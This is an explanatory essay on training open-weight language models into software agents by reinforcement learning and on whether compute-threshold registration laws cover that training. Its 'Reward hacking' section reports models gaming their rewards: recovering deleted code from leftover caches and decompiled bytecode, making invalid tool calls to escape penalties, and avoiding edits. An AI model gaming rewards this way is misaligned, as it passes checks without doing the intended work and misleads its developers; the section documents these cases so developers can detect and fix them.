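# Turning existing language models into agents by reinforcement learning, and whether compute-based registration covers it

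## Base models, agents and the compute that laws count

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. These start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. The first and usually largest training run is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of data. Post-training is all later training of the weights. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives the results and continues towards a goal. For instance, it might open files, edit code and run tests until a bug is fixed.

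Developers now train models specifically for this kind of work. Agentic post-training is post-training on tasks in which the model takes many steps, uses tools and sees their results. Whoever does it need not have made the model. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further, and the existing model that someone trains in this way is here the base model, whether it comes fresh from pretraining or has already had tuning for chat. (Many technical papers keep the term for models fresh from pretraining.)

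Governments have begun to use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to scrutinize. They set a compute threshold and presume that any model trained with more computation than that needs a closer look. This approach suits models whose abilities come from very large training runs. It may work less well if someone can turn a finished model into a capable agent with a small fraction of the original computation.

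### One model, three conditions

Qwen2.5-72B is an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, which pretrained it on about 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question or produce more questions like it. Alibaba then tuned the model for conversation and released it as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This is a chat model, which replies to a request and then waits for the next one. If a user pastes in a bug report, the model can suggest a repair, but it has no way to open the faulty file or run the tests.

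A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) put the Qwen chat model in a harness with ordinary shell commands, a command that replaces chosen lines in a file, some search tools and a "submit" command that ends the attempt. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model uses to write its next command. Without any change to its weights, the model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects in which hidden tests decide whether a repair works. It mainly struggled to follow instructions and kept producing badly formatted commands.

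The team, mostly from the cloud company Nebius, then changed the model's weights while keeping its tools the same. They had the model attempt each training task ten times, kept the 6,548 attempts whose repairs passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them, which raised the score to 20.5%. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes new attempts and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised the score to 35.7%, and a second stage with longer attempts raised it to 39.0%.

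A little notation keeps these conditions apart. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the maker of the Cursor code editor, defines an agent as something that receives a task $x$, takes actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and gets back responses $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ from its tools. Let $h_i$ stand for all that the model has before it when it chooses action number $i$: the task, its own earlier actions and the responses to them. It picks the action by sampling from

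$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i),$$

the probability of each possible action given that history. One complete attempt, with all its actions and responses, is a rollout. The $\theta$ stands for the weights. A harness decides which actions are possible and what comes back as $y$, and it usually adds instructions to $x$. Training alters $\theta$. A plain chat exchange is the limiting case with a single action and no response from any tool.

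The effects of training and of the harness are easy to confuse. Golubev and colleagues list the same untrained Qwen chat model at 25.4% on the same benchmark in another group's set-up, more than double the 11.4% they measured themselves. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, by further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2 scores 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1% when Cursor runs it in its own harness, but Moonshot reports 73.0%. The apparent gain from training is therefore either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which Kimi K2.5 score is used as the baseline. On CursorBench, the company's private benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. A comparison isolates the effect of training only if the harness stays the same. Even then it may favour the trained model, because Cursor trained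 Composer 2 in the same harness it used for the test.

Some writers on governance draw the line elsewhere. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "systems gain" for improvements that come after standard post-training, and they include fine-tuning for a narrow use alongside harnesses and tools. This grouping suits their concern, which is that the original developer cannot foresee what others will build on a model. But it hides a difference that matters for a law based on training compute. Agentic post-training adds to the compute count, and the amount matters, while a new harness adds nothing because it involves no training.

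### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

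For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, another 4. For Qwen2.5-72B the estimate is

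6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about what 41,000 A100 chips could do in a week at their full rated speed, which real training runs never reach.

The simple formula needs two adjustments. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each token, so $P$ means the active parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so each training token takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP, less than half the 4.3 × 10^11 that Qwen2.5-72B needs. The total parameter count can therefore be a very misleading guide to training compute. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the rollouts from which it learns. This takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, which the simple formula leaves out.

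The definition of training compute is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a widely used database of models, generally uses the term for the compute used in the final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it. Some laws define it differently.

### Why lawmakers chose it

The case for training compute starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developer uses more compute for pretraining. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler accept that these links are loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they defend it because the alternatives are harder to use. A regulator cannot test a model before it is trained, but a developer can estimate the compute for a large run by putting the model's size and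 the amount of data into the formula above. The developer knows both in advance because the chips cost millions of dollars, so the run has to be planned. Afterwards, a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the design. A threshold also spares small firms, because runs large enough to reach it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at 2024 chip rental prices, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter, then decide what a developer must do based on tests of the model itself.

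One of the two main compute thresholds comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says the provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. Otherwise it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

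The higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the US government about models above that threshold, including planned ones, and to report the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though US state law still uses the figure. The order had barely begun to have an effect by then. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and no known model above 10^26.

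The drafters of these rules had good reason to think mainly of pretraining. In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its act, so counting the rest would have made little difference to any total. Heim and Koessler advised leaving the rest out. They argued that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining (around 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model). Developers, often at other companies, also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting the compute each time would be a heavy burden.

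Yet the same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If an improvement that uses 1% of the training compute can be worth a fivefold increase, the compute it uses is a poor guide to its importance. Heim and Koessler propose testing the improved model, and repeating the tests periodically, to detect gains that the compute figure misses. That works for a developer who is already under supervision, but does much less about a newcomer who downloads the weights.

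### Two senses of "below the threshold"

People who say that agentic post-training happens below the threshold can mean either of two things, and the difference affects which rules are relevant.

Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, which is 2.2 × 10^24 below the European threshold of 10^25. Suppose another company then trains it to act as an agent, using 1% of the pretraining compute, or 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total would still be under 7.9 × 10^24, so neither company would have to notify anyone because of the threshold, even under a rule that counted both companies' compute together. The added training would have to use about 28% of the pretraining compute for the total to reach the threshold.

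In the other sense, the base model is above the threshold and only the added training is below it. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another trains it further with 5 × 10^23. The total is about five times the European threshold, but the second company's share is only a twentieth of that threshold. The original developer already has duties and has presumably tested the model it released. Whether anyone must test the second company's agent depends on whether the law counts all the compute used to train the model or only the second company's share, and on which company it holds responsible. A regulator worried about the first sense might lower the threshold, but that would not fix the second, where the problem is how the law treats modifications.

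### The argument in four premises

The worry about compute-based registration comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Capable base models exist whose training compute is below the thresholds.
2. Making such a model into an agent takes little further compute.
3. The gain in the ability to act is large.
4. The rules attach duties to pretraining runs, or to totals that this step does not cross.

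If all four conditions hold, a developer can produce a capable agent without any compute-based rule requiring a report, a test or a registration. If the first condition fails because the base model is above a compute threshold, a version of the argument still applies under the second sense of "below".

Models just under the European threshold are easy to find. Besides Qwen2.5-72B, Epoch AI names Llama-3 70B, from Meta, and Yi Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Whether such models are "capable", as the first premise requires, depends mostly on how good an agent they can become, and here the first premise is in tension with the third. Epoch AI points out that training in reasoning, which is closely related to agentic post-training, works well only on a strong pretrained model. The further a base model lies below the threshold, the less its later training may achieve. Better algorithms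 have the opposite effect, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so more and more models as able as those a fixed threshold originally covered fall below it.

On the second premise, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of pretraining compute. That is a fair description of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a modest set of examples, but long runs of reinforcement learning can take much more. Epoch AI's essay estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took somewhat under 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, its presumed base, and puts the share for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at one fifth. It also reports that compute for such training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace cannot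 last long, because post-training would soon use more compute than pretraining. Still, the second premise could well stop being true of the leading developers while remaining true of a small team with a downloaded model, which a registration law is most likely to miss.

The scores above support the third premise, although a better harness alone can produce part of a gain. It is also disputed whether training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has but seldom shows (elicitation) or adds new ones. Careful tests of the base model could in principle have revealed the danger beforehand only in the first case.

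The fourth premise is a claim about legal texts, so it has to be checked rule by rule. It looks plausible as a generalisation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of threshold rules, finds that every rule it lists depends on training compute and that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses when it runs. But agentic post-training is still training, so a rule that sums compute across all stages includes it. Under such a rule, the premise holds only while the total stays below the threshold. The European Commission has a separate test for people who modify a model, set at one third of the original training compute.

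### When a rule covers the step

A compute-based registration rule covers agentic post-training only if it counts the compute used in the added training, makes a particular person or company responsible for the resulting agent, and requires registration while the information is still useful.

The revoked American order covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above its 10^26 threshold, wording that could either include or exclude fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, whereas Epoch AI describes the order as adding pretraining and post-training compute together.

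Composer 2 shows why the question of who is responsible should be considered separately. Moonshot made the base model, Cursor trained it further, and Fireworks AI helped to run the model that generated the rollouts, on clusters in the United States and Europe. Moonshot cannot report training that others do with its weights. Fireworks could confirm how much generation it ran, but not what the trained agent can do. Cursor is the obvious company to ask, but a law that covered only the original developer, or only companies whose own runs exceed a threshold, would not cover Cursor.

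It is harder to time a registration duty for agentic post-training than for pretraining. A pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP is a single planned expense, and a government that hears of it in advance can insist on good security for the weights before there is anything to steal. Agentic post-training can happen in stages. Golubev and colleagues began a second stage, with longer attempts and harder problems, as progress in the first was levelling off, and a company can continue like this for months after the base model's release. A duty that arises only when the original developer releases its model would miss this later training, while one that arises only after a serious incident would come too late to prevent the incident. To be useful, the duty has to arise before the newly trained agent is put to work, whether for customers or inside the company that trained it.

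## How reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks works

Agentic post-training repeats one cycle many times. The model attempts a batch of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Golubev and colleagues repeated this cycle more than 100 times to train their Qwen model. The details of a single cycle explain much about the whole process, including how good the base model must be for training to work.

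### One bug, from report to reward

One example task is to fix a bug in DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had loaded a dataset of ten rows, removed one and saved the result, but the function that reports the dataset's size still returned ten. The developers fixed the bug by adding one line of code.

The environment for this task is a copy of DeepChem from before the repair. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated container where the agent's commands cannot damage anything else. Golubev and colleagues instruct the model to give one command per turn, advise it to reproduce the error first, and forbid it to change the existing tests. In a successful rollout, the model might copy the user's example into a short script, run it and get the wrong size. It would then search the library for the function that saves data, open the file containing it and add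 a line. Finally, it would run the script again, get nine rows and submit.

In the notation of the Composer 2 report, the bug report is $x$, the command that creates the script is $a_1$, and the sandbox's response is $y_1$. The model samples its first action from $\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_1)$, where the history $h_1$ contains only the bug report. Each step adds an action and its response to the history, so $h_2$ contains $x$, $a_1$ and $y_1$. Because the model samples its actions, repeated attempts at the same bug can differ. One might edit the wrong function, and another might repeat the same search until it runs out of turns.

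When the model submits its repair, the training software runs a test that the model has not seen. For the DeepChem bug, the test builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the reported size is nine. The reward is 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it fails, and earlier steps receive no reward. Most tasks also list tests that passed before the repair and must still pass. The DeepChem task lists none, so a repair that fixed the bug but broke another function would still receive full reward.

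Developers often adjust this basic reward. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with each step after the tenth, up to the step limit. In the first stage of training, the limit is 40 steps, so a successful attempt of 25 steps receives a reward of 1 − 15/30 = 0.5, and one that uses all 40 receives 0. Cursor also rewards concise code and penalizes habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished.

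### From rewards to new weights

A reward of 1 means little in isolation. If every attempt at an easy bug passes, one more pass is no reason to change the model. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, deals with this by training a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024, needs no second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each reward with the group's average:

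$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta}.$$

$R^{(i)}$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the attempt's advantage, which applies equally to every token the model wrote in that attempt.

Suppose the model tries to fix the DeepChem bug eight times and two attempts pass. With no length penalty, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer an outcome is, the larger its advantage in absolute value. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, the one failure gets −2.65.

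The training software now makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the changing weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The software adjusts the weights to maximize the average, over these tokens, of

$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}\right),$$

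where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Golubev and colleagues set $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.3 in their first stage. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10, the software gains nothing by raising it above 0.13. In a failed attempt, it gains nothing by lowering it below 0.08. The model therefore changes a little, makes new attempts and changes again. Each cycle of the first stage took 300 problems with ten attempts at each, or 3,000 rollouts, and produced between two and eight updates of the weights.

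Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and a small example shows why. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but a slight length penalty leaves four of them with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four real successes and four failures would get exactly the same numbers. The division has turned a trivial difference in length into a signal as strong as the difference between a working repair and a broken one.

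### Why the base model must already succeed sometimes

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. A length penalty can break the tie, but only by favouring shorter failures, which would train the model to produce shorter failed attempts. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a training framework from Huawei, therefore treat the difficulty of the tasks relative to the model as a primary concern.

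If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success. At 20%, the chance is about 83%. Out of 100 groups, the weaker model therefore learns from about eight and the stronger model from about 83, although both have to generate all 800 rollouts. Groups in which every rollout succeeds are also useless for training, because they contain no failure to compare with. At a success rate of 90%, this happens in about 43% of groups.

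Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every task as equally hard, while in practice successes cluster on the easier ones. The Qwen chat model had an 11.4% success rate on SWE-bench Verified. If that rate had applied equally to every problem, ten attempts would have produced at least one success on about 70% of them, but Golubev and colleagues measured 31.0%.

The researchers therefore began by training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, a step known as rejection fine-tuning. Of about 72,000 attempts, roughly 9% passed. To raise the pass rate, they had added a worked demonstration to the model's instructions, in which an agent repairs a script that prints the wrong prime numbers. They removed the demonstration for training, so the model learned to behave the same way without it. They also left out individual turns that contained formatting errors, such as issuing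 several commands at once. Afterwards, the model solved 43.0% of benchmark problems at least once in ten attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reinforce.

Many recipes include such a warm-up. Cursor gave Composer 2 a short phase of supervised training on coding tasks before reinforcement learning. A base model that already acts competently needs a warm-up less. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model that solved 47.4% of their SWE-bench Verified problems before they trained it.

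The supply of useful tasks also changes as the model improves. For their second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed problems the model had never solved and problems it solved about two-thirds of the time or more. This cut the pool from 7,249 to 2,028.

In the first premise of the argument, "capable" therefore means in practice that the base model already solves a fair number of the training tasks, even if unreliably. Such a model is a good candidate for agentic post-training. A regulator or the original developer could check this by running the model several times on each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once.

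### Imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning

These methods are easy to confuse because they all change the weights in the same basic way. Leaving aside refinements such as clipping, each one moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{history}),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that makes a token more likely and $w$ is how much that token counts. What separates the methods is who produces the rollouts and how $w$ depends on the result.

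| Method | Who produces the rollouts | $w$ for a success | $w$ for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human examples | People, before training | 1 | Usually left out |
| Distillation | A stronger model, called the teacher | 1 | Usually left out |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model itself, before training | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | The model itself, again in every cycle | Positive | Negative |

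Distillation and rejection fine-tuning are both kinds of imitation. (In a stricter sense of "distillation", the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than only the tokens the teacher chose.) Distillation can teach a model to do things it would almost never have tried, because the teacher demonstrates them, whereas rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use only the model's own attempts. Of the three methods, only reinforcement learning directly makes particular mistakes less likely.

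Distillation is common. Six of the nine trained software agents that Golubev and colleagues compare learned from a stronger model. This makes it harder to judge an agent by its training compute, because a student may need only a small training run when much of its skill comes from a teacher that someone else trained with far more compute.

Some recipes mix the approaches. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor added text feedback to the rewards when it trained Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. When the model made a mistaken tool call, the team inserted a hint about better tools into its context, then used the corrected output to train the model to work without the hint.

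### Which actions earned the reward

A rollout is a long text in which the model's tokens alternate with the sandbox's. Only the model's tokens count in the update, because the software masks the sandbox's tokens by giving them no weight. Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also teach the model to write test results, when it should be learning to write repairs. The model still reads the masked text and uses it to choose each action.

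The software must therefore track exactly which tokens the model wrote. This is hard because many harnesses shorten or rewrite the history during a long task to save space, so the final transcript may differ from the model's actual inputs and outputs. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the tokens as the model generates them. If they cannot reliably match a piece of rewritten history to the recording, they leave it out of training.

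Even with masking, GRPO gives all the model's actions in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of how much each one helped. If a successful rollout includes a dozen pointless searches, training makes them more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug. If the model finds the right file but then botches the repair, training discourages both steps. These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, because useful actions appear more often in successful ones, but the signal is noisy. Golubev and colleagues call this problem, known as credit assignment, a fundamental challenge for their method.

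Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use partial progress as extra evidence. They give each state of a repair a score,

$$\Phi = 0.05\,N + 0.2\,V,$$

and credit each action with the change in $\Phi$ that it causes. $N$ measures how much of the relevant code the model has found. A relevant file counts 0.2 once its name appears in a search result and 1 once the model has seen its contents, and $N$ is the average over all the relevant files. $V$ measures the state of the tests:

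$$V = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b.$$

Here $p$ is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass and $b$ is the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if the model has broken any of the originally passing tests.

For example, a bug might have one relevant file, two failing tests and 100 passing ones. A search that finds the file's name earns 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and opening the file earns another 0.04. The model's first edit fixes one of the failing tests but breaks five of the passing ones, so $V$ is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375 and the edit earns 0.075. A second edit fixes everything and earns 0.125. The total is 0.25, and any other sequence of steps with the same start and finish would earn the same total. Reading the file a second time earns nothing, and the model cannot collect extra reward by breaking something and repairing it,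 because the loss and the gain cancel.

Cui and colleagues also assign a fraction of each later gain or loss to the actions before it, so a good search gets some credit for the edit it made possible. They add all this to an advantage based on the final result. That advantage can be as large as 1 in either direction, so the final tests still count the most.

Measuring $V$ requires running the tests in the middle of a rollout, which could slow the rollout down. Cui and colleagues keep a second copy of the sandbox, repeat every file-changing action there, and run the tests while the model is working on its next step. This added about two seconds to the average rollout. The extra credit also seems to help. A model with 9 billion parameters trained with it reached 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified and needed fewer turns than the same model in otherwise similar training without it, which reached 59.4%.

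The method requires knowing which files are relevant. The training data or the real repair can identify them, but an open-ended task often provides no such information. The method also requires a base model that sometimes succeeds. On bug-repair tasks, Cui and colleagues set aside any group of attempts that all fail and try the task again later. Partial progress could in principle provide a signal from those groups, but the researchers use it only to refine comparisons between successes and failures.

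On very long tasks, the history may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Composer 2 handles this by summarizing its work and continuing from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the resulting chain of work and summaries, so training discourages summaries that omit something the model later needs.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

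Golubev and colleagues trained synchronously on 16 machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. The weights could change only after all the rollouts in a cycle had finished and the tests had run. Some rollouts end after a few commands and others use every turn they have, so much of the hardware can sit idle while the slowest ones finish. The team accepted this idle time for the sake of simplicity.

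In asynchronous training, some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. Cursor also loads new weights in the middle of a rollout, so an attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under another. Asynchronous training uses the hardware efficiently, but it updates the weights using attempts that an older version of the model made. The ratio $\rho$ corrects for modest differences between versions, but it does so less well as the differences grow.

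It also fails if the recorded probabilities are wrong, which happened to Golubev and colleagues even though their set-up was synchronous. Midway through training, they upgraded the program that generates text, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten cycles, because the model was now sampling from different probabilities than those used in the formula. Performance recovered when they turned this filtering off.

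Liu and colleagues show how fragile this training can be. They trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already sometimes solve, to see whether it would learn to solve even these reliably. With two publicly available recipes, one synchronous and one asynchronous, the success rate climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. One cause was that the harness often corrected the model's malformed commands or offered a hint. If the attempt then succeeded, the training rewarded the malformed command too.

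Requests were also spread unevenly across the six text-generating engines. At one point, one engine had 186 requests while the others had eight. The resulting delays left many rollouts more than four updates out of date, the limit beyond which the software discards them. Spreading the requests evenly cut the discarded rollouts from 27 per update to fewer than one and nearly halved the time each update took. With all the corrections in place, the model solved about 95% of the 160 tasks late in training and did not collapse.

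They did this on a single machine with eight GPUs. A small team therefore doesn't need a large cluster to train a small model this way, but until recently it needed a lot of engineering skill, which a list of hardware would not show. Published recipes reduce the skill needed, which matters for the second premise, about how little the added training takes.

### Making environments

Reinforcement learning on software needs projects that run, with bugs to fix and tests that check whether a fix works, whereas pretraining needs text. These projects usually come from the history of open-source software. A developer's past change supplies the bug report, the code before the change, and often a test that the old code fails and the fixed code passes. The dataset builder then has to install everything the old version depended on.

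Golubev and colleagues started with SWE-rebench, a public dataset of 21,336 such tasks from about 3,400 Python projects. They kept 7,249 after removing tasks with unclear descriptions, changes to more than seven files, or tests that required the model to guess the exact name of a new function. They also ran the tests 50 times to find any that gave different results on identical code, since these would make the reward random.

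Other builders manufacture tasks. Cui and colleagues describe how SWE-smith inserts artificial bugs into real projects to create tens of thousands of tasks, and how SWE-Universe collects on the order of a million real ones. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used a method it calls feature deletion, in which an agent removes a feature from a working project without breaking the rest. The model being trained then has to reimplement the feature, and the feature's original tests provide the reward.

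Tests that developers wrote for their own use are unreliable for scoring a model's work. Liu and colleagues took 17,861 public tasks whose tests correctly failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. They had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs from the bug report, then scored them as in training. On 5,351 of the tasks, nearly a third, a wrong repair earned full reward. On 1,233 others, the tests checked for something missing from the bug report, so a model could fail even if it did everything described there. Liu and colleagues rewrote those reports and kept 7,500 tasks in all. A model with access to the correct answer made the judgements, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the wrong repairs did pass the tests.

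Running the environments is a separate expense. Cursor gives each environment its own virtual machine and can start more than 500 of them a second in each cluster. Most of this work runs on ordinary processors, so a count of training FLOP would probably leave it out.

A company with many customers can also use their work as an environment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to Composer into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the new version against its benchmarks and releases it, all in about five hours. Cursor can therefore produce several new versions in a day, each with slightly more training than the last.

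### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task the developer intended. Feature deletion produced some elaborate examples while Cursor was training Composer 2.5. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a program that checks Python code, worked out the cache's format and recovered the name and inputs of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a Java program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools.

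An engineer who had lost some source code might reasonably do the same, and the model need not have intended to cheat. Attempts in which the model found the leftover files passed the tests more often, so they received positive advantages and became more common. In these attempts, the model practiced recovering deleted features, although Cursor had set the task to give it practice in writing them.

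Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and the model began to make invalid calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. In the eight-attempt example, an ordinary failure would have an advantage of −0.58 and a discarded attempt would have none, so training favored invalid calls on hard tasks. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, when part of the reward depended on the model's edits, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of editing fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

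Some developers discard rollouts that exceed the maximum length, because an unfinished attempt is hard to score. Golubev and colleagues warn that the same mechanism applies here. In many of these rollouts the agent is stuck in a loop, so if developers discard them, nothing discourages looping, and it can become more common. Du and colleagues exclude a rollout if the sandbox crashed but keep it if the model reached the length limit.

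The other main defence is to keep the answer out of reach. Du and colleagues hide the project's version history, which may contain a later repair, and restrict internet access through a process that the agent cannot alter. Cui and colleagues undo and penalize any change to the protected test files. These measures don't fix weak tests, which will accept a wrong repair even from a model that has followed every rule. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that cheats in a simulated environment simply gets a higher score, so the developer has to examine the rollouts to find out how the model earned it.

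## How much compute the base model and the later training take

The first two premises of the argument are that capable base models exist below the registration thresholds and that training one into an agent adds little to its total compute. Developers publish enough about pretraining to check the first premise fairly closely. They publish much less about reinforcement learning, so the second depends on a few disclosed runs and some arithmetic.

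### Base models under 10^25 FLOP

Besides Qwen2.5-72B, common starting points include Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models and those of DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, and Alibaba gives a figure of 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its successor comes in two sizes. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. The formula 6 × P × D, with active parameters for P, gives these estimates:

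| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% | 7.8% |
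| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |

All five fall below the European threshold, and none comes close to the American figure. (With total parameters in the formula, V4-Pro would come out at 3.2 × 10^26, above both.)

The estimate of V4-Pro's pretraining compute is 3% below 10^25 operations, a gap smaller than the estimate's likely error. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes much more compute on long texts, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each by imitation and then GRPO, and trained a single model to match them. If this later training took even 10% as much compute as pretraining, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25. The released V4-Pro could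 therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on which operations a regulator counts.

These models are capable enough to satisfy the first premise. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro does about as well as the leading open models on public agent benchmarks and slightly worse than the best closed ones. V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on several of those benchmarks but does worse on the harder tasks. These scores are self-reported. They are for models that have already had agentic post-training, so they are evidence of what the base models can become with that training.

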